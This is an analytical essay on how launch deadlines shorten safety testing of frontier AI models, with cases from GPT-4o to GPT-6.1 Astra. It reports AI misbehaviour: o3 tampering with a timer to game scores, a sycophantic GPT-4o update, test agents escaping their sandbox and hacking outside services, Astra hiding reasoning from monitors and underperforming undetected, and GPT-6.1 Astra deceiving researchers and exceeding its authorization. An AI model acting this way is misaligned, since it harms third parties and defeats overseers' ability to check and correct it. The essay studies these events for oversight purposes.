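# Release pressure and safety evaluation of AI systems: how deadlines shorten testing and what can hold a release back

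## How a release gate works and how a launch date can weaken it

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, test each new model before releasing it. Some tests measure ordinary performance, while safety evaluations measure what harm a model could do or help someone do, and how well the developer's safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and restricted access) work. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that names the risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies around the time of a 2024 AI summit in Seoul (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

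A developer that promises not to release a dangerous model usually also has a launch date, and so do its rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists such races among the factors that make every other AI risk worse, because they push developers to deploy before they have tested enough. How this pressure affects a release depends on what has to happen between the end of training and the launch.

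### From the end of training to the system card

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tracks three kinds of capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model can therefore do a good deal of harm without reaching either threshold.

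Every covered model first goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide that the model is above or below the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, a round of red-teaming (experts trying to make the model misbehave) or an outside assessment.

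These external evaluators include government institutes and independent organisations such as METR. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators can often only put questions to the model and read its answers, without seeing its internals. OpenAI went further in November 2026, agreeing to give METR and three other evaluators access inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

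If a model has reached High, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report that covers the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee sits above the leadership and "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved", according to OpenAI's (2025) update for the Paris AI summit. The last step is the system card, in which the developer publicly reports the evaluations and safeguards.

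Some of this may have changed. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The separation matters because a rule about public release doesn't address damage a model causes while the company is still testing it.

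### What counts as a gate

A release gate is a rule that a developer may not release a model until the model meets a stated condition. OpenAI, for example, requires High models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. The word "sufficiently" leaves the company a lot of discretion, but a loosely worded condition can still stop a launch. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of the company's head of safety systems.

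A waiver is a decision to release a model that has not met the condition, or to change the condition so that the model meets it. The second kind is much harder for outsiders to notice because the release then breaks no rule.

A release condition is a gate if the launch has to move when the condition is still unmet on the day. People often use the word for something weaker. A developer can miss a target and carry on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, contains something close to a gate and a target. The company believes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a frontier training run continues, but treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as an "aspirational north star". A disclosure duty obliges the developer to publish or hand over its results, so a developer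 can report a bad result and still launch on schedule. Belfield distinguishes this duty from a later stage of regulation in which a government would decide, on the evidence of independent tests, whether to authorise the release. A review after release can catch unexpected uses and lead to a withdrawal, but by then people already have the model.

### Five ways in which a date acts on the tests

The most direct effect of a tight launch date is less time for testing. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, and they judge that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

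A developer can also keep the testing period the same and run fewer tests. OpenAI says it relies on automated evaluations partly because it releases models more frequently, and it does the slower deep dives periodically or when the advisers ask for them. Tests are easiest to cut when no rule sets a schedule for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of zero for evaluation frequency because the developer had not set a time interval or an amount of computing power after which it must test again.

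One reasonable argument for a shorter list is that many tests measure much the same thing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports an attempt to predict a new model's benchmark scores from older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error on the remaining scores was 22.9% with one known score and 5.1% with ten. But these are general benchmarks, and the method relies on new models resembling old ones, so it should be trusted least for a dangerous ability that no earlier model had.

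Sometimes testers have plenty of time, but with an earlier version of the model. Before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red-teamers snapshots from different stages of training and safety work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Early snapshots help testers find problems sooner, and they are probably the only way to get months of outside testing without delaying the release by months. But further training can remove a flaw the testers found or add one they never saw. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly even within the 20 business days before release, so a longer testing period can make this problem worse.

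Changing the threshold alters what the test results mean without changing the tests. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are real limits, but a competitor's conduct can still lower OpenAI's requirements, and OpenAI will most want to lower them when a competitor launches a model.

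Finally, a developer can launch a model before finishing its tests. For example, the results of a laboratory study of biological risks might arrive a month after the public release. This is hard for outsiders to establish. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda to the system cards of models already in use, but they cover updates and new variants, and a reader cannot tell from an addendum's date whether the test was late or the model was new.

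### A schedule that slips by three weeks

Suppose a developer plans ten weeks of training and four weeks of testing, with the launch on the first day of week 15. Training runs three weeks late and ends with week 13. The company has told customers the date and does not move it, so one week is left for testing. Because testing comes last, any earlier delay shortens it when the launch date is fixed. Here, a 30% overrun in training cuts testing by 75%.

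Four weeks is 20 working days, the figure in the European code, and one week is five. If setting up access and writing the report take two days in either case, testing time falls from 18 days to three, a cut of about 83% rather than 75%.

Suppose the testers find a failing safeguard on the third day, and repairing and retesting it takes eight working days. On the original plan, the work ends on day 11, with nine days to spare. On the compressed plan, it ends six working days after the launch date, so the company has to delay the launch, restrict the release or ship a known flaw. The compressed schedule works only if the tests find no problems, which gives everyone involved a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. Extra staff help when existing tests can be run in parallel, but much less when someone has to design a test, run it, find out why it broke and run it again.

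### How much a week of testing can find

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the loss. It assumes that the AI model has one serious flaw, that testers are equally likely to find it in any week in which it is still hidden, and that finding it takes eight weeks on average. After t weeks, the chance that the flaw is still hidden is e^(-t/8), and the chance that testers have found it is 1 - e^(-t/8).

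For one week, that gives 1 - e^(-1/8), or about 12%. The four weeks of the original plan give 39%, and 26 weeks give 96%. The eight-week figure is made up for illustration. Testers reportedly had roughly half a year with GPT-4, while some testers of OpenAI's later o3 had days.

The people who decide on a release must instead judge how likely it is that a flaw exists when the tests have found none. The last column shows this probability, calculated with Bayes' rule and assuming they put the chance of a flaw at 50% before testing.

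| Weeks of testing | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Chance that it exists after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 47% |
| 4 | 39% | 38% |
| 8 | 63% | 27% |
| 26 | 96% | 4% |

A clean week should hardly change anyone's mind. "We tested it and found nothing" is a true sentence in every row of the table.

The constant rate is the weakest assumption. Charnock and colleagues describe testers who find obvious problems quickly with existing tools and need longer to build new ones. One week of testing will therefore have a better than 12% chance of finding an obvious flaw. If a subtle flaw needs two weeks of preparation, one week of testing has no chance of finding it, and four weeks have a probability of 1 - e^(-2/8), about 22%. The calculation also assumes that the testers could find the flaw eventually. If they can only question the AI model from outside, some flaws may stay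 hidden however long they look, and the curve levels off below 100%. The calculation treats the AI model as fixed, although each new snapshot makes earlier findings less relevant. It also counts weeks, but effort would be a better measure because a larger team may search faster. OpenAI regards any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which is also the right way to read a clean result.

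### When a waiver pays

Whether a company gains by waiving its own gate comes down to an inequality:

V × d > p × F + R + H

V is what each week of earlier release is worth to the company, and d is the number of weeks saved. On the other side, p is the chance that someone enforces the rule, F is the penalty if they do, R is the expected loss of reputation, and H is the expected harm the company itself will bear.

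Take invented figures in millions of dollars. A week is worth 10 and the waiver saves three weeks, so the gain is 30. The penalty is 100 with a 10% chance of enforcement, which counts as 10, and R and H are 5 each. The cost is 20 and the waiver pays. Either the penalty or the chance of enforcement would have to double before the company broke even. (A later section, on contracts, uses real sums.)

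V depends heavily on what competitors do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He called that substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), and he wrote of "costly delays" (quoted in Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI says that its own pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it chose to pause without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). Both companies have an interest in presenting their caution as a sacrifice, but it is still true that each company loses less by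 waiting if everyone waits.

For a voluntary promise, p × F is close to zero, and only reputation and the company's own losses weigh against the launch. Litigation may change that. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court had ruled on the claim at that point.

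H leaves out harm to people whom the company never compensates. So a developer can estimate every term correctly, act on the result, and still release too early from everyone else's point of view. The inequality shows which terms a law or contract would have to change, but it does not predict what a given company will do, since executives sometimes hold a model back at a loss.

### The case for speed

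Delaying a release also deprives the public of the system's use, so waiting does not always reduce total harm. In the detection model, three more weeks of testing raise the chance of finding the flaw from 12% to 39%, or by about 28 percentage points before rounding. If there is a one in ten chance that the flaw exists, the extra weeks catch it in about 2.8% of cases. Even if the developer then always repairs it, the delay is worthwhile only if the harm would be more than about 36 times the value of three weeks' use. A flaw that could help someone kill thousands of people would easily exceed that threshold, but many lesser faults would not. Further weeks of testing also add less and less, and under the same assumptions a 27th week raises the chance of finding the flaw by less than half a percentage point.

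Delaying a release can also withhold safety benefits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is now a "defender's window", a brief period in which capable models can help people find and fix software weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Even while announcing his delay, Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing its great benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would get there first, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The argument about defenders seems to me the stronger of the two, but it supports giving defenders the model early, not releasing it to everyone at once. A staged release can do this by giving selected users access before the public.

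Some faults also appear only in use. Belfield notes that people often learn what a system can do only after its training, or even after its deployment, and no team of testers will try everything that millions of users try. Past a certain point, further testing before release will not reveal these faults. Developers still have to run the tests that would find faults, and the case for releasing at that point depends on their being able to act on what users discover. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work.

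## GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro: testing fitted to the launch date

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a well-documented early case of a company fitting its safety tests to a launch date. The model, built to power ChatGPT, could take spoken and visual prompts as well as text. The Washington Post described the testing in a July 2024 report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported rushed launches and inadequate testing, in an article summarised in Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) confirmed parts of the Journal's timetable from their own sources and added to it in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. Almost all the insiders spoke anonymously, so their claims are most reliable where OpenAI confirms them.

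### A launch set for the day before Google's

OpenAI's leaders chose a date in May, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun, according to the Post's report in the Sun Journal. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI scheduled its event for 13 May to draw attention away from the new AI features Google was due to present at its developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI denies this and says that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

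The staff who test for catastrophic risks anticipated the problem. In April, a representative of that team spoke with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and they agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time with the results. The tests took one week. A source told Kahn and colleagues that staff were given nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. If those nine days ran up to the launch, they began on about 4 May.

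The one-week figure covers only the catastrophic-risk tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, the company's outside red-teamers worked from early March until late June, which gave them about ten weeks before the launch and about six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have concerned multimedia features that OpenAI had initially held back from the public. Still, the early red-teaming was no substitute for the compressed week, because the catastrophic-risk tests determined whether OpenAI's own framework allowed the release.

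OpenAI's critics and its representative agree that the testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. The representative called it sufficient but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said on the record that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the tests by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. That claim rests on anonymous sources, and OpenAI answered that it had followed a deliberate process.

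Murati could ask for a delay and had sometimes obtained one over the objections of the commercial teams. This time, one source says, the safety teams pleaded with her and she told them that the date could not change. The fallback plan partly made up for this, because a tester who found a problem would have had to ask the company only to swap one version for another, which is much easier than asking it to cancel a live event. But the plan only helped if testers found the problem before the launch.

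When GPT-4o launched, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, and had said it would not release a model rated high or critical in any of them. It published ratings for GPT-4o of low in three categories and "borderline medium" in persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. A source told Kahn and colleagues that, after the launch, a safety researcher found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion and told coworkers that the right rating might be high.

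OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the method of the later tests, and that GPT-4o's medium rating was correct. So the company confirms that tests after the launch gave worse results, and disputes only what the results meant. It may well be right, but Kahn and colleagues do not report what the flaw was, so outsiders cannot check. OpenAI also pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who had used the model safely. That is weak evidence about persuasion in particular, because people who believe something false after a chatbot persuaded them are unlikely to report it as a harm. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category when it revised its framework in April 2025.

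Fundraising, like a rival's conference, can set a release date. OpenAI unveiled its next major model, o1, in September 2024 while trying to raise as much as $7 billion. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted a fast release largely to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead, and that he overruled teams who thought the model was not ready. Staff were reportedly still refining its answers for helpfulness and safety weeks after the launch, work they would normally finish beforehand. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release on the record and said it showed rigorous evaluation.

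### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

By the following spring, outside testers were making the same complaint. On 11 April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The system card for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, is dated five days later. According to TechBriefly (2025), the newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week. They said testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some of its concerning capabilities only after two months.

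A Financial Times (2023) article published before the dispute supports the six-month figure. It described a red team that had probed GPT-4 over six months. One member, Andrew White, used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He also connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. OpenAI then stopped the model from giving such answers before releasing it more widely.

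The discovery after two months is the most troubling part of the comparison. If GPT-4's testers had worked to GPT-4o's nine-day timetable, OpenAI would have launched GPT-4 about seven weeks before they made that discovery. But testers with six months work differently from testers with nine days, and may leave the most worrying questions until later. Testers in 2025 also started with everything GPT-4's testers had learned.

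OpenAI defended its testing by saying that automation had made it more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The argument has some merit, and the outside tests of o3 help to show how much.

OpenAI (2025) summarised those tests in its system card of 16 April 2025. The evaluator METR tested earlier versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days. That is longer than "less than a week", but it includes at most 11 working days, about half of the European code's 20. The US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, which looked for deception, and Pattern Labs, which tested hacking skills, also had early access. OpenAI's summary gives a duration only for METR's work, so some of the other testers may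 have had only the few days that the newspaper's sources described.

METR found that o3 tried reward hacking, or getting a high score by some route other than doing the task, in about 1% of all attempts. If the rate were exactly 1% on every task, a tester would have a 37% chance of never seeing the behaviour in 100 attempts and a 5% chance in 300. Heidecke's side of the argument is strong here, because a computer can run another 200 attempts overnight and a longer testing period adds nothing.

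In one of METR's tasks, by contrast, o3 had to make a piece of graphics-chip code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, it successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer so that it recorded almost no running time. An automated test that relied on this timer would have counted the result as excellent. Someone had to suspect the scores and check how the model got them, which takes time again with each new model.

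Other tests are slow because people have to build them first. To learn how much a model could help with a biological weapon, a developer can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on specialised material, and then test it. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI responded that no standard requires such tests and that it documents its methods openly. Even if both statements are true, they don't show how dangerous the newer models would be after the same fine-tuning.

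The newspaper's sources also objected to testing unfinished versions, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI said the versions it handed out were nearly identical to the final models, and that outside assessors received both early versions and the final launch candidates of o3. But METR's results are for earlier versions, so anyone relying on them has to trust OpenAI's claim that little changed.

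None of this shows that o3 was unsafe to release. METR did not think its results indicated a significant catastrophic risk, Apollo considered catastrophic harm from the model's scheming unlikely, and Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Two weeks of testing also revealed cheating that ordinary users would want to know about. But METR added that testing a model only after it is fully trained provides limited assurance, and that it might not have been able to detect o3 hiding its abilities. One tester used the word "reckless" to the Financial Times. That is a judgement about how OpenAI made its decision, and a good outcome does not settle whether the judgement is correct.

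### The flattering update of April 2025

Later that month, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had passed its tests. The update, rolled out on 24 and 25 April, made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In a case reported in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Lawsuits over GPT-4o were filed later.

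This case is much better documented than the others because OpenAI published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), within days. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several "reward signals" and adjusting the model to produce answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

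Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company went ahead on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' concerns, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

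The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. People tend to like agreement, so a flattering model will score well on a test of whether users are pleased, and the training had already used the same kind of approval. A larger or longer A/B test might only have made the company more confident. Only the expert testers had evidence that did not depend on what users enjoyed.

OpenAI does not say that a deadline led it to release the update, and the update broke no release rule. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress, not to block launches. It then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, based on testers' impressions if necessary, "even when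 metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

The promise would let a measurement block a release, and it gives testers with concerns something to cite. But it sets no score, and the company that wants to launch still decides how serious those concerns must be to stop it. The withdrawal was quick. OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. It could presumably have replaced GPT-4o just as quickly in 2024 if it had believed the later persuasion results.

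### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a launch without its report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card (Google's term for a system card). The card was still missing on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to violate three sets of promises. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for major releases more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar commitments under the G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

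A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, answered that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. If that is accurate, only the publication was late. This matters for safety because a company can act on its test results even if no one else sees them. With GPT-4o, the reported failing was in the testing itself. Its system card was late too, since it describes red-teaming up to late June and so cannot have been complete when the model launched in May. OpenAI also published the card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after its release.

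Google answered on the record, but nobody outside the company confirmed its answer at the time. The spokesperson did not say whether the UK or US government institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models. Google had also promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments, and Nolan and Kahn consider the spokesperson's failure to say a possible second breach.

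It is less clear than the headline suggests that Google broke its word on the model card, because none of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from the three commitments sets a deadline for publication. Without a deadline, a company can say for weeks that a card is "forthcoming" while people use the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, took the natural view that reporting should keep pace with releases, and he urged lawmakers to require such transparency. Google could have removed much of the doubt by publishing a dated list of the tests it had finished, which would have taken far less work than the full card.

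## OpenAI in 2026: hurried tests, a security breach and a cancelled release

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would ship on time. The New York Times made the exchange public on 29 September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which DT Next reprinted. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, which the company dismissed or acted on too slowly.

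This is better evidence than most of the complaints about GPT-4o, because the reporters read messages from the exchange. But they paraphrase the executives' answer and do not name the executives who gave it. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, recognises "a need to move faster" on security, and had slowed some development. His reply, as the Times printed it, does not dispute the emails or the executives' answer. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses, but OpenAI had already confirmed part of the story in August.

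The complaint about GPT-4o and o3 was that testers had too little time to find out what the models could do. These employees worried that a model might cause harm during the test itself. A test of hacking ability gives real tools to a capable model that refuses few requests, so if the test is carelessly prepared, the model can do damage before anyone considers releasing it.

### From the warnings to the breach

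In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Some of them left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

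The Times reports the warnings and the breach in sequence but does not show that one led to the other. It does not report which tests the emails were about, or that executives, to save time, rejected a proposal for stricter monitoring of the July evaluation, which would connect the schedule to the breach.

The employees were right about at least part of the monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It attributed this to concentrating on the work it considered riskiest, rather than to haste.

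Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20% to what the monitored work needs. If a round of tests takes ten days and uses all the computing power the testers have, monitoring would extend it to 12 days. Two extra days would matter to a company that had given its testers nine days for GPT-4o, so a tight schedule is at least a plausible reason for leaving some tests unmonitored.

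OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but it did not use them in this evaluation. Testers have good reason to switch off refusals and filters, but not a monitor that alerts staff when a model leaves its test environment. Under the new system, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

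Other incidents suggest that the monitoring was inadequate. A later review at OpenAI found more cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time, according to DT Next. OpenAI's models also accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation. Australia learned of a June incident only in September, through an email to a public mailbox, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

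Similar incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic are one reason to doubt that OpenAI's schedule was decisive. Anthropic's models had received internet access by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, so a configuration error may be enough to cause such an incident. These companies compete with OpenAI, though, and may have hurried too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic of the company, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, but that its competitors were not much better.

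### GPT-6 Astra: a release at the highest risk level

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI was preparing that summer, was not involved in the breach. But on 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

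At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. For cybersecurity, under the framework of April 2025, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

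Between July and September, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work, some because of the breach and some because of Astra's test results, but it did not halt all work on Astra. The stopped work included reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good attempts.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
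| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet tools | Immediately after the breach | Gradually, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the breach | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | 7 August | Gradually, with much of it still on hold on 18 August |

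The pauses had a commercial cost. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic had announced days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios reported. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests of 2025. If Freedman is right, a company that ignores its safety staff finds it harder to staff its research teams, even when no regulator or customer objects.

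It is unclear whether these pauses satisfied the framework. OpenAI can argue that it specified stricter controls on the day it announced the finding and stopped whatever did not meet them. Under a stricter reading of the framework, the company would have to write a Critical standard, with pass marks, and hold back development until it had done so.

The standard in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, has no pass marks. It requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model for serious attacks, and that quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. In the same statement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Nobody outside the company had a chance to discuss the standard before OpenAI applied it.

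To show that attackers would struggle to misuse Astra, OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, a large improvement on the 59% refused by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again, and if attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI can't rely on refusals alone. The company also has filters and account monitoring behind them.

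OpenAI built a test for harmful actions by the model itself, based on the July breach. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. As with o3's reward hacking, how much Astra's result reassures depends on the number of tests. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, and its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

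The same overview contains the strongest argument against the release. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI answers that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Both points are reasonable, but they mean OpenAI was relying more on the model's good behaviour at a time when that behaviour was becoming harder to check.

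On 1 September, OpenAI declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The release began two days later. The safety work had lasted much longer, since 27 days had passed since the August announcement, but outsiders had only those two days to respond to the company's reasoning. OpenAI published most of the detail only at launch, in the system card.

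OpenAI staged the release by ability, planning to give advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary users got a more restricted version, and OpenAI warned them that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted that drawback, which shows it cared about more than a quick and popular launch. The staged release also gave defenders the early access that supporters of a fast release argue for.

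### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancelled release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at completing tasks without human help. It cancelled the release on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story.

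OpenAI's own description was milder. Saachi Jain, who now heads safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. On the second fault, The Korea Times reports more plainly that the model was not always honest about what it had and had not done.

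Jain also described a trade-off: OpenAI wants an agent to stay within its authority, but not to be "lazy" and give up at the first obstacle. If a user asks for a set of files to be updated and one is locked, a lazy agent stops there, while a persistent one may look for another way in, perhaps with a password it found elsewhere and had no permission to use. Training that rewards only finished tasks rewards the persistent agent. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the same training may have produced both the improvement OpenAI wanted to sell and the fault.

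The two faults are worse together because a user can often undo an unauthorised action if the agent reports it, but not if the agent hides it.

### Why this gate held

OpenAI has explained the cancellation only briefly, so any fuller account of its reasons is inference.

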